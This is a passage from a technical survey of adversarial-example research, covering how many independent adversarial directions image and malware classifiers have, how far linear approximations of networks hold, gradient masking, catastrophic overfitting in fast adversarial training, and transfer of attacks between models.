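| Convex optimisation in one linear region | 2.58 |
| GAAS | 44.28 |

On a deeper fully connected network, the convex method found no solution for any tested digit, even with an ℓ2 budget of 5, while the fast gradient sign method fooled the network every time. The successful attacks must therefore have left the original linear region or reached some class other than the second most likely one. This limits what the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks can explain, because a single linear region does not extend far enough. If one gradient step works because the network is nearly linear, neighbouring regions must have similar slopes.

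Tramèr and colleagues regard the success of GAAS as further evidence that networks are too linear. The comparison with the other methods adds little to that evidence, because their failures do not depend on how close to linear the network is over the whole perturbation budget. The second-order method fails because its first direction uses up the gradient, and the convex method fails because it cannot search beyond one region.

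#### Malware and features that can only be on or off

DREBIN is a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. Tramèr and colleagues described each app with 1,000 yes-or-no features, selected from about 500,000. Their models classified more than 94% of the apps correctly.

With such data, an attacker can only turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, so two perturbations that flip the same feature always change it in the same direction. Their dot product is therefore the number of features they both flip, and they are perpendicular only if that number is zero. The only way to get perpendicular perturbations is to divide the features into separate groups, which is wasteful for photographs.

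Tramèr and colleagues formed the groups with a variant of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses the model's derivatives to rank features by how much changing them helps the attacker. The original attack changes one or two features, recomputes the ranking and repeats. The variant computes the ranking once, then goes down the list and puts each feature in whichever group with room left has the lowest total score so far. With at most 10 features per group, it found at least one successful perturbation for 89% of apps and 42 on average.

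Randomly flipping 10 features caused no more errors than the models made on unaltered apps, so the choice of features matters. However, the researchers did not check that every altered app still worked as before. A flip that breaks a malicious app is useless to an attacker, so there may be fewer than 42 practical attacks.

These 42 directions are more separate than 42 GAAS directions for an image. If a developer removes the features that one group uses, the other groups are unaffected, whereas all GAAS perturbations depend on the same movement along the gradient. All the groups could still work by shifting the same score inside the model.

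### Counts on handwritten digits

The published counts for single models use different norms, budgets and search methods:

| Data and model | Budget | Perpendicular directions found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ℓ2 length of 5 | 44.28 on average, over 200 for the most vulnerable digits |
| MNIST, convolutional | ℓ2 length of 5 | 15.18 on average |
| DREBIN, neural network | 10 flipped features | 42 on average |
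| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 4/256, 10/256 or 16/256 per pixel value | Over 50 for 30% of images |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 after adversarial training | 10/256 or 16/256 per pixel value | None for about 80% of images, 90 or more for most of the others |

The figures for MNIST and DREBIN, 44 and 42, are similar by coincidence. They depend on the chosen budgets, an ℓ2 length of 5 for MNIST and a limit of 10 flipped features for DREBIN, which have no common scale.

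The two MNIST networks have the same perturbation budget, and the convolutional one has about a third as many adversarial directions as the fully connected one. Under the linear formula, its boundaries are roughly 1.7 times as far away, although averages can hide large differences between digits. The convolutional layers may not be the reason, because that network was also trained with a random 20% of the pixels ignored at each step, and the fully connected one was not.

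#### A budget of 5 is large

The MNIST budget of about 0.18 per pixel is nearly three times the largest change per pixel in the ImageNet experiment, and it is visible on a plain black background. Tramèr and colleagues show digits shifted by a length of 4 towards the average image of another class. People can still read them easily, but some contain a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

A perturbation of length 5 is also large compared with the distances between classes. When the researchers moved digits towards the nearest test digit of another class, a logistic regression's predicted class changed after an average distance of about 4. A perturbation of length 5 could therefore move many digits much of the way towards a real example of another class. Even if most of the altered images are still legible, the counts describe visible changes to simple images and give little indication of how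 many imperceptible changes would fool a model.

A smaller budget would reduce the counts sharply. At a length of 1.5, or about 0.05 per pixel, the linear formula gives averages of roughly 4 for the fully connected network and between 1 and 2 for the convolutional one. These are extrapolations, because Tramèr and colleagues report counts for only one budget.

#### Random points in the span

Random mixtures of successful directions fooled the fully connected network in 99% of cases, but the convolutional network in only 80%. Tramèr and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the directions span a dense space of adversarial inputs, but the figures depend on whether the mixing weights could be negative, which the paper does not state.

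On a linear classifier with two classes, at most half of the random mixtures could succeed if positive and negative weights were equally likely, and all should succeed if no weight was negative. The convolutional network's 80% fits neither case. Clipping pixels to the valid range could make some mixtures fail, having more than two classes could let some reversed perturbations succeed, and curvature could have either effect. Reporting how often the reversed perturbations succeed would help distinguish these explanations.

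The paper similarly claims that every perturbation of length ε in the space spanned by the convex method's solutions is adversarial, because the network is linear there. This is true only of weighted averages of the solutions. Suppose the second most likely class starts 2 points behind and a perturbation puts it 1 point ahead, a gain of 3. If the reversed perturbation stays in the linear region, it puts that class 5 points behind, and the network becomes more confident in the right answer.

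### Counts on photographs

The ImageNet experiment in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* used 500 photographs that the networks classified correctly. At each one, the researchers searched for up to 100 successful directions using the Hadamard construction.

The standard Inception v3 network had more than 50 directions for 30% of the photographs. If the network were linear, 50 successful directions would mean that a full sign step achieves at least √50, or about 7, times the gain needed to fool it. At the largest budget of 16/256, a step of about 2.3/256 would be enough. That is plausible for an undefended network, since Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph with a step of roughly 1/256, about one level of an 8-bit pixel.

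The full range of the counts is unknown because of the limit of 100, which is small compared with the number of pixel values in a photograph. The limit would also make an average misleading, so the proportion of images above a given count is a better statistic.

#### Why a count of zero does not mean safety

In a second Inception v3 network, adversarially trained with single-step attacks, about 80% of photographs had no successful direction at the two larger budgets. Most of the rest had 90 or more.

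These figures suggest that the network is extremely fragile at a minority of images, but other measurements in the same paper contradict their suggestion that it is safe at the rest. The network misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs and 26.6% after a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. When the researchers used half of that budget for a random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

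Given these error rates, the random-step attack must have fooled the network on at least 55% of the photographs that the network originally classified correctly. GAAS found successful directions for only about 20%. If the two samples of photographs are comparable, more than 40% of the images with a count of zero have an adversarial example within the budget. This is gradient masking, and GAAS is especially vulnerable to it because it builds every candidate from one gradient at the original image.

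The linear formula fails badly for the adversarially trained network, and the length of the gradient does not indicate this. The length averages 0.17 for that network and 0.10 for the standard one. If the ℓ1 norms differ in the same proportion, the formula predicts nearly three times as many directions for the adversarially trained network, but the search found none at most images.

High counts are also hard to interpret on this network. In a set of 100 Hadamard perturbations, each follows the sign of the gradient in 55% of the pixels and opposes it in 45%. On a nearly linear network, that small surplus matters a lot, because random signs in a large image would match the gradient almost exactly half the time. If the gradient is misleading, however, the perturbations may succeed for an unrelated reason. For example, the image may lie so close to the boundary that ordinary noise is enough to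 cross it. Random sign vectors of the same size would be a useful control.

The researchers also trained a version of Inception v3 partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks. Only a small fraction of photographs had many successful directions on this network, which the paper describes as more robust. Its gradient is also more informative, since an attack with two gradient steps does better than the random-step attack. On the earlier adversarially trained network, the random-step attack did better, with an error rate of 64.8% against 58.3% for the two-step attack.

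Yet both attacks still fool the new network about as often as they fooled the earlier one. The low counts show that few directions work when an attacker computes the gradient only once, but not that the network resists an attacker who computes it twice.

### Later measurements

Researchers have rarely repeated these counts. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, applied the Hadamard construction to two groups of five convolutional networks that jointly classify CIFAR-10 images. One group was trained normally, and the other was trained with an added penalty when its members' loss gradients pointed in similar directions. With budgets of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 per pixel value, they were consistently less likely to find a given number of perpendicular directions for the group trained with the penalty. They plot these probabilities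 but give no average count.

The linear formula predicts a lower count. The average of five gradients of equal length is as long as each of them if they all point the same way, but only 1/√5 as long if they are perpendicular to each other, which reduces the predicted count to a fifth. But a lower count could also come from a less informative gradient. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their defence only with adversarial examples from substitute models, so their results do not rule this out.

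Their description of the method also mistakenly lists a Hadamard matrix of order 25, alongside those of order 4, 36 and 64. No Hadamard matrix of order 25 exists, because the dot product of any two different rows must be zero, and with 25 entries of ±1 it is always odd. The 25 may be a misprint for 16.

Hooda and colleagues extended the theory to deepfake detectors that combine several models, but they measured how often attacks on their detector succeeded and did not count the adversarial directions.

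No GAAS count for a transformer appears to have been published, although transformers now perform many of the tasks that convolutional networks did in 2017. The closest result is in *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), which measures adversarial sparsity, or how hard it is to find a successful perturbation when its direction is restricted. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 labelled 97% of ordinary images correctly and none under attack. Its adversarial sparsity for ℓ2 perturbations was 0.183, almost the same as that of a convolutional network trained with similar data augmentation. This suggests that the two types of network are similarly vulnerable, but adversarial sparsity does not count the perpendicular directions that would fool a transformer.

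## How far from an input the linear approximation holds

GAAS uses a single gradient but moves the image by the full perturbation budget, so the predicted count depends on how well the linear approximation holds at that distance.

### Crossing activation boundaries

A step large enough to fool a ReLU network usually passes through many linear regions, and the gradient changes at each boundary, where a unit switches on or off. The linear approximation can still hold because each switch adds or removes only one unit's contribution to the gradient.

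Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, of which 500 are on. Each active unit contributes a vector of length 1 to the gradient, in a direction unrelated to the others, so the gradient has a length of about √500, or 22. If one unit switches off, the gradient turns by about 2.6 degrees. If 25 units switch off and 25 others switch on, the old and new gradients still share 475 of their 500 terms. The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.95, so these 50 changes turn the gradient by only about 18 degrees.

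In real networks, the gradient changes more at some region boundaries than at others. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference between the gradients of adjacent regions as a substitute for the second derivative, and shows that this difference is largest when a unit in the narrowest layer switches. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that different training techniques produce completely different regions at similar accuracy. *How Local Is Local Enough* also credits them with finding that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions. The size of a single region is therefore a poor measure of how far the approximation holds, which has to be measured over a finite distance.

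### Measuring the linear regime

*How Local Is Local Enough* reported such measurements in November 2026 for image encoders. An encoder converts an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from which a final layer can compute class scores. The derivatives of these numbers with respect to the pixel values form the Jacobian matrix J. Under the linear approximation, a step of length η in direction u moves the embedding by ηJu.

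The researchers compared this prediction with the actual movement, averaging over directions:

- The size ratio is the mean squared length of the actual movement divided by that of the predicted movement.
- The mean cosine is the average cosine of the angle between the two movements.

The size ratio and the mean cosine both equal 1 if the encoder is linear. The departure scale is the smallest step at which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the mean cosine falls below 0.9. Its unit is the gray level, a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value. For an ImageNet photograph, one gray level is an ℓ2 length of about 1.52.

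They tested seven trained encoders on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The encoders included convolutional networks and transformers, and some had learned from images without labels or from images paired with text. For each photograph, the researchers used 2,048 random directions and 17 step sizes between 0.0066 and 66 gray levels. They also tested the most sensitive direction, in which the Jacobian predicts the largest movement. The table gives the median departure scales in gray levels, with one column for a looser tolerance of 50%:

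| Encoder | Random directions | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.0066 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.0066 or less |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.0066 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.0066 or less |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |

Rounding pixel values to 8 bits causes a typical error of 0.29 gray levels, so saving a photograph as an ordinary image file usually moves it further than the departure scale of every encoder except DINOv2. The experiments that counted adversarial directions on ImageNet used perturbation budgets of about 4, 10 and 16 gray levels, which are 13 to 320 times the median departure scales in random directions.

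The comparison is indirect because the study measured embeddings, not the loss. An embedding can move in ways that hardly affect the class scores, so the loss could follow its linear prediction over a greater distance. However, the gradient of any function of the embedding is a combination of the Jacobian's singular directions, which include the most sensitive one. The linear regime was shorter along the singular directions reported for all seven encoders than along random ones, so there is little reason to expect a longer one along attack directions.

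#### What happens beyond the departure scale

Along random directions, the embedding at first moves further than predicted. The median size ratio (actual movement divided by predicted movement) peaks at values from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP, then falls below 1 at steps of 4 to 20 gray levels, depending on the model. In the most sensitive direction, the embedding moves less than predicted from the start. The Jacobian predicts a movement 130 to 220 times as long as in a random direction, but at a step of about one gray level the embedding typically moves less than a fifth as far as predicted.

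The researchers also tested directions in which the Jacobian predicts no movement. For ResNet-50, these make up at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. Perturbations of around one gray level in these directions typically moved the embedding as far as the Jacobian predicts for a random direction. This matters for GAAS because its perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the gradient. In the earlier example with 16 directions, the perpendicular part had a length of 4.84, out of a total length of 5. The linear approximation assumes that this part has no effect on the loss, but at a budget of several gray levels it probably does, and the effect could help or hinder the attack.

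#### The effect of training

Before training, the median departure scale was 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 0.26 for ResNet-50. After training, it was between 0.12 and 0.16 for all three. In another ConvNeXt-T, which the researchers followed through 128 epochs (passes through the training data), the scale fell to 1.4 by the end of the first epoch and 0.17 by the end of the last. The theorems on random networks show that they are nearly linear over the whole distance an attack needs. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether this near-linearity survives training, and these encoders lost most of it.

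Adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets barely changed the departure scale. ResNet-50 networks trained with budgets from 0.03 to 5 had median departure scales between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, while the predicted movement shrank by a factor of about 41 over the same range. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 extended the linear regime. The median for ResNet-50 rose from 0.23 to 0.38 gray levels, while ConvNeXt-T went from 0.13 to 0.42 and a vision transformer from 0.23 to 0.77. At 8/255, the median for ResNet-50 fell to 0.09. The median stayed below one gray level for every adversarially trained network.

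### Why gradients remain useful

An attack can work outside the linear regime if the gradient still predicts the direction in which the scores will move. *How Local Is Local Enough* tested this with ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data. ODIN changes every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient, to raise a score based on the network's highest class probability. On four ImageNet classifiers, this step was longer than the departure scale for at least 93% of images. The score still changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of them, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

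DeepFool, which steps to the nearest boundary of a linearised classifier, also needs the size of the change to be right. It steps 2% past the predicted boundary and repeats the procedure if the label has not changed. The first step would always succeed on a linear classifier, but it changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images on the four ImageNet classifiers. The gap between the two class scores typically moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, and the 2% margin was too small to make up for most of these shortfalls. Steps within the departure scale succeeded for 57% to 90% of images. Longer steps succeeded for at most 6% on three of the classifiers and 25.5% on ConvNeXt-T.

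An attacker with a budget of several gray levels can succeed despite such errors. DeepFool's first step had a median length of 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels, so a step of 4 gray levels is at least 30 times as long and can cross the boundary even if the scores change by a small fraction of the predicted amount. Counting adversarial directions requires a more accurate approximation, because each of 50 perpendicular perturbations has only about 14% of the full step's predicted gain.

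These results support a weaker form of the linearity explanation. The gradient at an image usually predicts which way the scores will move, but extrapolating the loss linearly over the whole perturbation budget is unreliable. A successful single-step attack is therefore poor evidence that the loss is linear all the way to the adversarial example.

### Gradient masking

Gradients also tend to become misleading under adversarial training with a single-step attack. The training loss is low if the network resists every perturbation within the budget, but it is also low if the loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the single step misses nearby adversarial examples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* calls the second case a degenerate minimum.

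The paper examines the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the direction counts. Kurakin and colleagues had trained it with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. On 1,000 test photographs, the researchers compared the loss after this step with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. The single step reached 19% of that loss on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (The paper says the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats the fall to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares of the optimum.)

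The average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. If the loss were linear, both attacks would find the same perturbation and the cosine would be 1. The standard network's cosine of 0.13 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, so even that network is far from linear by this measure. Its two perturbations are still related, since unrelated directions in an image of this size typically have a cosine below 0.01.

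On the adversarially trained network, the error rates given earlier were higher for an attack that took a random step and then a gradient step than for one that took two gradient steps. A random direction was therefore a better first step than the network's own gradient, which reveals the masking. On the standard network, the random step also helped, raising the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, but two gradient steps gave a higher rate of 86.3%.

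Adversarial examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 produced an error rate of 36.3% on the adversarially trained network, about ten percentage points higher than the single-step attack that used the network's own gradient. An attacker with access to a network's weights should do at least as well as one without it, so this result also suggests that the gradient is misleading.

The adversarially trained Inception is a counterexample to the idea that a network must be nearly linear to be vulnerable. Its loss is less linear than the standard network's, but simple attacks still fool it on many images.

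### Catastrophic overfitting

The change from an informative gradient to a misleading one can happen very quickly. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting: during single-step adversarial training, a network that has become fairly robust suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Around epoch 23, the network changed as follows:

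| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level FGSM reached, so FGSM's single step was close to the best attack. Afterwards, the network appeared to have become much more robust when tested with FGSM, but PGD fooled it on every image.

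Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter became an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Its output was negative almost everywhere on an unaltered image, so the ReLUs that followed it were mostly off. Faint random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. By contrast, each unit in the earlier example with 50 crossings contributed only a little to the gradient.

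#### Shorter steps and aligned gradients

Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point helps prevent the collapse, and attributed this to the greater variety of training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that variety is not the reason. PGD training reached 50.48% robust accuracy, and it reached 50.64% when they reduced the variety by requiring every pixel to change by the full budget.

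They argued that the random start helps by shortening perturbations, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At a budget of 8/255, it reduces the average ℓ2 length to that of a plain step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with a 7/255 step gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A plain step of 8/255 gave 36.35%, even though they stopped training before the collapse in all three cases. The random start only postpones the collapse to larger budgets. It raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

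Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tested, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The penalty helps by keeping the single-step attack strong, so the network continues to train on difficult examples. It does not directly make the loss less steep, because it depends only on the gradient's direction. In this case, linearity mainly benefits the developer, who can find good training examples with one gradient.

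*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to the training images may make explicit alignment unnecessary. According to *SORA* (2026), other methods adapt the size of the attack step during training.

#### Recent explanations

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern.

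*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the network's weights. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. More frequent measurements showed that the drop took only about 75 training batches. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the single-step and PGD directions had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32. A three-step attack did not reveal the collapse and gave a robust accuracy of 86%, so using a few steps rather than one does not guarantee a reliable test.

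Pan also interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. The training loss was therefore almost the same for a network with an informative gradient as for one with a misleading gradient, so training did not return the weights to the robust ones.

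Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. The resets prevented the collapse in every run when combined with a training method that keeps the network's outputs similar on original and altered images. They failed with plain FGSM training, where the drift eventually affects the average too.

Catastrophic overfitting is stronger evidence than the Inception network against the claim that linearity is necessary for vulnerability. After it occurs, gradients at neighbouring points are nearly perpendicular, yet PGD succeeds on every image.

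### Why a more linear loss can go with more robustness

Undefended networks show a large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks, and successful adversarial training nearly closes it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under attacks with a budget of 4/255, before and after further training on adversarial examples:

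| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD with 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The network became harder to fool, but a simple attack worked almost as well as a complex one. The loss also became much less curved. The researchers concluded that linearity is good for robustness, contrary to Goodfellow's hypothesis.

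Their argument uses a second-order approximation of the loss. Suppose the loss must rise by c to cause an error, the gradient has length ‖g‖, and the largest curvature is ν, in the same direction as the gradient. The shortest successful perturbation then has the length

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. With a curvature of 4 it is 1/2, and with a curvature of 12 it is 1/3. The loss starts with the same slope in each case, but upward curvature makes it rise faster. The linear formula for the direction count doesn't account for the shorter distance. If the loss curves only along the gradient, halving the distance to the boundary quadruples the number of perpendicular adversarial directions.

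Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness by training networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after normal training. Reducing curvature therefore produced much of the robustness that adversarial training does, but not all.

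#### Penalizing the error of the linear prediction

Qin and colleagues measured nonlinearity directly, as the largest difference between the actual loss and its linear prediction anywhere within the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps:

| PGD steps during training | Typical size of the linearity error | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
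| 1 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 46.14% |

Training against the weak attacks masked the gradients without making the network robust, while training with four attack steps worked almost as well as with 16. Penalizing the linearity error gave a similar result with less computation. A network trained with this penalty alone, using two gradient steps to find the largest error, reached 44.50% accuracy under the strong attack.

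To train the ImageNet network that kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, Qin and colleagues also penalized the change in loss that the gradient predicts. Adversarial training reached 39.7% at the same budget and took 36 hours, compared with 7 for their method. At 16/255, the two methods were nearly equal, at 6.1% for theirs and 6.3% for adversarial training.

The penalty works because the loss cannot rise by more than the predicted change plus the linearity error. That sum is small only if the loss is shallow as well as nearly linear. With cross-entropy, a low linearity error makes the loss shallow too. Leaving aside the error of a second-order approximation, Qin and colleagues prove that

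|g·r| ≤ √(2E/p)

where E is the linearity error and p is the probability of the correct label. If p is 0.9 and E is 0.1, the predicted change is at most 0.47, so the loss can rise by at most 0.57. An error requires a rise of at least 0.588, so this image is safe within the budget.

#### A linear loss is not the same as a linear classifier

Cross-entropy can produce a large linearity error even when the classifier is linear. For the earlier two-class linear classifier, which five perpendicular perturbations could fool, a step of length 5 towards the boundary raises the loss from 0.11 to 2.86, while the linear approximation gives a loss of only 0.61. The linearity error is therefore about 2.26, all of it from cross-entropy. A penalty on this error would make the classifier's score less steep, since the score has no curvature to remove.

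This resolves much of the apparent conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues. Their argument was about class scores that respond too strongly to many small changes to the input, and penalizing the curvature of the loss can reduce that response. The success of these penalties therefore does not show that steep, linear scores are safe.

The same distinction helps explain how adversarially trained networks can have small linearity errors but short departure scales. Qin and colleagues measured the error in units of loss, while *How Local Is Local Enough* measured it relative to the predicted movement. Adversarial training makes the predicted movement much smaller, so an error too small to change the label can still exceed 10% of that movement. For GAAS, the error in units of loss matters more, because each perturbation has to raise the loss by a certain amount.

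Steady gradients alone do not indicate how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and recorded every step of a PGD attack on 3,000 images per network. The adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and similar gradient alignment between successive steps, but their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished them better, because it depends on both how far the attack has to go and how steadily it advances.

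## Directions that fool two models at once

High dimension alone does not make adversarial sets of the measured size overlap between models, and even overlapping sets need not produce transfer. Tramèr and colleagues had expected high-dimensional sets to overlap, which would explain transfer.

### When two adversarial sets overlap

Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must share a line, because 2 + 2 is more than 3. Two 25-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST digits don't have to overlap beyond the zero vector, and they won't if they point in unrelated directions. The same is true of two 200-dimensional subspaces.

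Adversarial sets are cones, however, which overlap much more easily than subspaces. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of the maximum allowed size fools a model if its cosine with the gradient is at least α. Suppose two models have perpendicular gradients and the same α. The direction halfway between the gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it fools both models if α is at most 0.71, which is true whenever each model has at least two perpendicular adversarial directions.

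The argument behind Lemma 1 also gives the number of perpendicular perturbations that fool both models. If the gradients have a cosine of c with each other, the largest possible number is

⌊(1 + c) / (2α²)⌋

as long as this is below d. Models with parallel gradients share all their directions, models with perpendicular gradients can share half, and models with opposite gradients share none.

Transfer requires more than overlap, because the attacker computes the perturbation on one model without knowing the other's gradient. A step along the first model's gradient, which has cosine c with the second's, fools the second model only if c is at least α. The required cosine falls as the target's direction count k rises, from 0.25 at 16 directions to 0.1 at 100. If the gradients were exactly perpendicular, the step would not transfer at any k, to first order.

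### How many directions transfer

Tramèr and colleagues computed perpendicular perturbations on a source model and tested each one on a target model trained for the same task:

| Models | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 56% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 15% |
| DREBIN, neural networks | 42 | 22 | 52% |

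The abstract of the 2017 paper gives the dimension of the adversarial subspace as about 25, the figure people usually quote. This is the number of independent directions that transfer between one pair of fully connected networks when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited to 5.

The transfer counts also understate how many directions can fool both models at once, because GAAS aligned the perturbations with only the source model's gradient. An attacker who knew both gradients could choose perturbations partly aligned with each.

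A single gradient-aligned perturbation transferred in 94% of cases between the fully connected networks and in 69% between the convolutional ones. Individual directions from a larger set of k directions transfer less often because each has only 1/√k of the full step's predicted gain. With 15 directions, each has 26% of that gain, so a direction that fools the source may not fool a target that responds less strongly.

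Random mixtures of the source's directions did better, fooling the fully connected target in 89% of cases and the convolutional one in 63%. The linear approximation predicts this for mixtures with non-negative weights.

The convex search, which is limited to one linear region, produced perturbations that rarely transferred. On average, 0.45 of its 2.58 directions fooled the target model, and for 70% of digits none did. Its perturbations only have to cross the source model's decision boundary, so they may stop just beyond it, where the target model still gives the right answer.

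### The distance between two models' boundaries

If a perturbation has to overshoot the source's boundary to transfer, the distance between the two models' boundaries determines by how much. Tramèr and colleagues measured this distance for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They moved each test input in a straight line until the label changed, using three kinds of direction:

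- The legitimate direction leads to the nearest test input of another class.
- The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example, usually along the gradient.
- The random direction leads to a random input that the model assigns to another class.

They then followed the same line on a second model and measured the distance between the points where the two models' labels changed. For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. The models therefore have similar boundaries even along lines unrelated to an attack.

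For a pair of neural networks on MNIST, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96, well within the budget of 5, would therefore typically cross both. If the networks were linear and the shortest distance from the input to each boundary were the same, these figures would correspond to gradients about 33 degrees apart.

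When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which raises the required length only to 2.27. The researchers concluded that adversarial training had hidden the useful gradient without moving the boundary much. The support vector machine was an exception. When it was the source, the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger, probably because the implementation trained a separate classifier for each digit.

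### A perturbation computed without a model

One reason for boundaries to agree is that models learn from the same data. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers of 3s and 7s without using any model. They calculated the average 3 and the average 7, and moved every test digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
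|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. On DREBIN, a similar shift changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average and reduced accuracy to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

The reason is simplest for a linear classifier, whose weight vector must point at least partly along the difference between the class averages to separate the classes. Moving an average input from one class toward the other by half of that difference then brings it roughly to the boundary.

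For other models, the researchers treated everything before the last layer as a fixed mapping from inputs to features, and the last layer as a linear classifier of those features. The shift fools such a model if it also moves the features from one class average towards the other. Suppose it moves them by a times half the difference between the averages, and by b times the same length sideways. If Δ is the cosine between the last layer's weights and that difference, the theorem requires, on average,

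a ≥ 1 + b(1 − Δ)/Δ

The proof wrongly assumes that the sideways part of a unit weight vector is at most 1 − Δ. By Pythagoras' theorem, it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.6, the limit is 0.8, not 0.4. The printed condition is therefore too weak, and the paper's conclusion that every accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers on this task shares adversarial examples would need the corrected, stronger condition. The measured accuracies do not depend on the theorem.

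The experiment shows that a direction taken from the data alone can fool several kinds of model, at least when the change is large enough to see. The convolutional network still classified about three quarters of the shifted digits correctly and did not meet even the printed condition.

### Two vulnerable models whose attacks do not transfer

Accurate models that are vulnerable to attack are not always fooled by the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a counter-example from the same 3s and 7s. On the original digits, gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then allowed negative pixel values and changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

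Neither pixel predicts the class by itself, so the linear model gives them no weight. The quadratic model can multiply them, and the sign of the product identifies the class perfectly. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, a standard example of something a linear classifier cannot learn.

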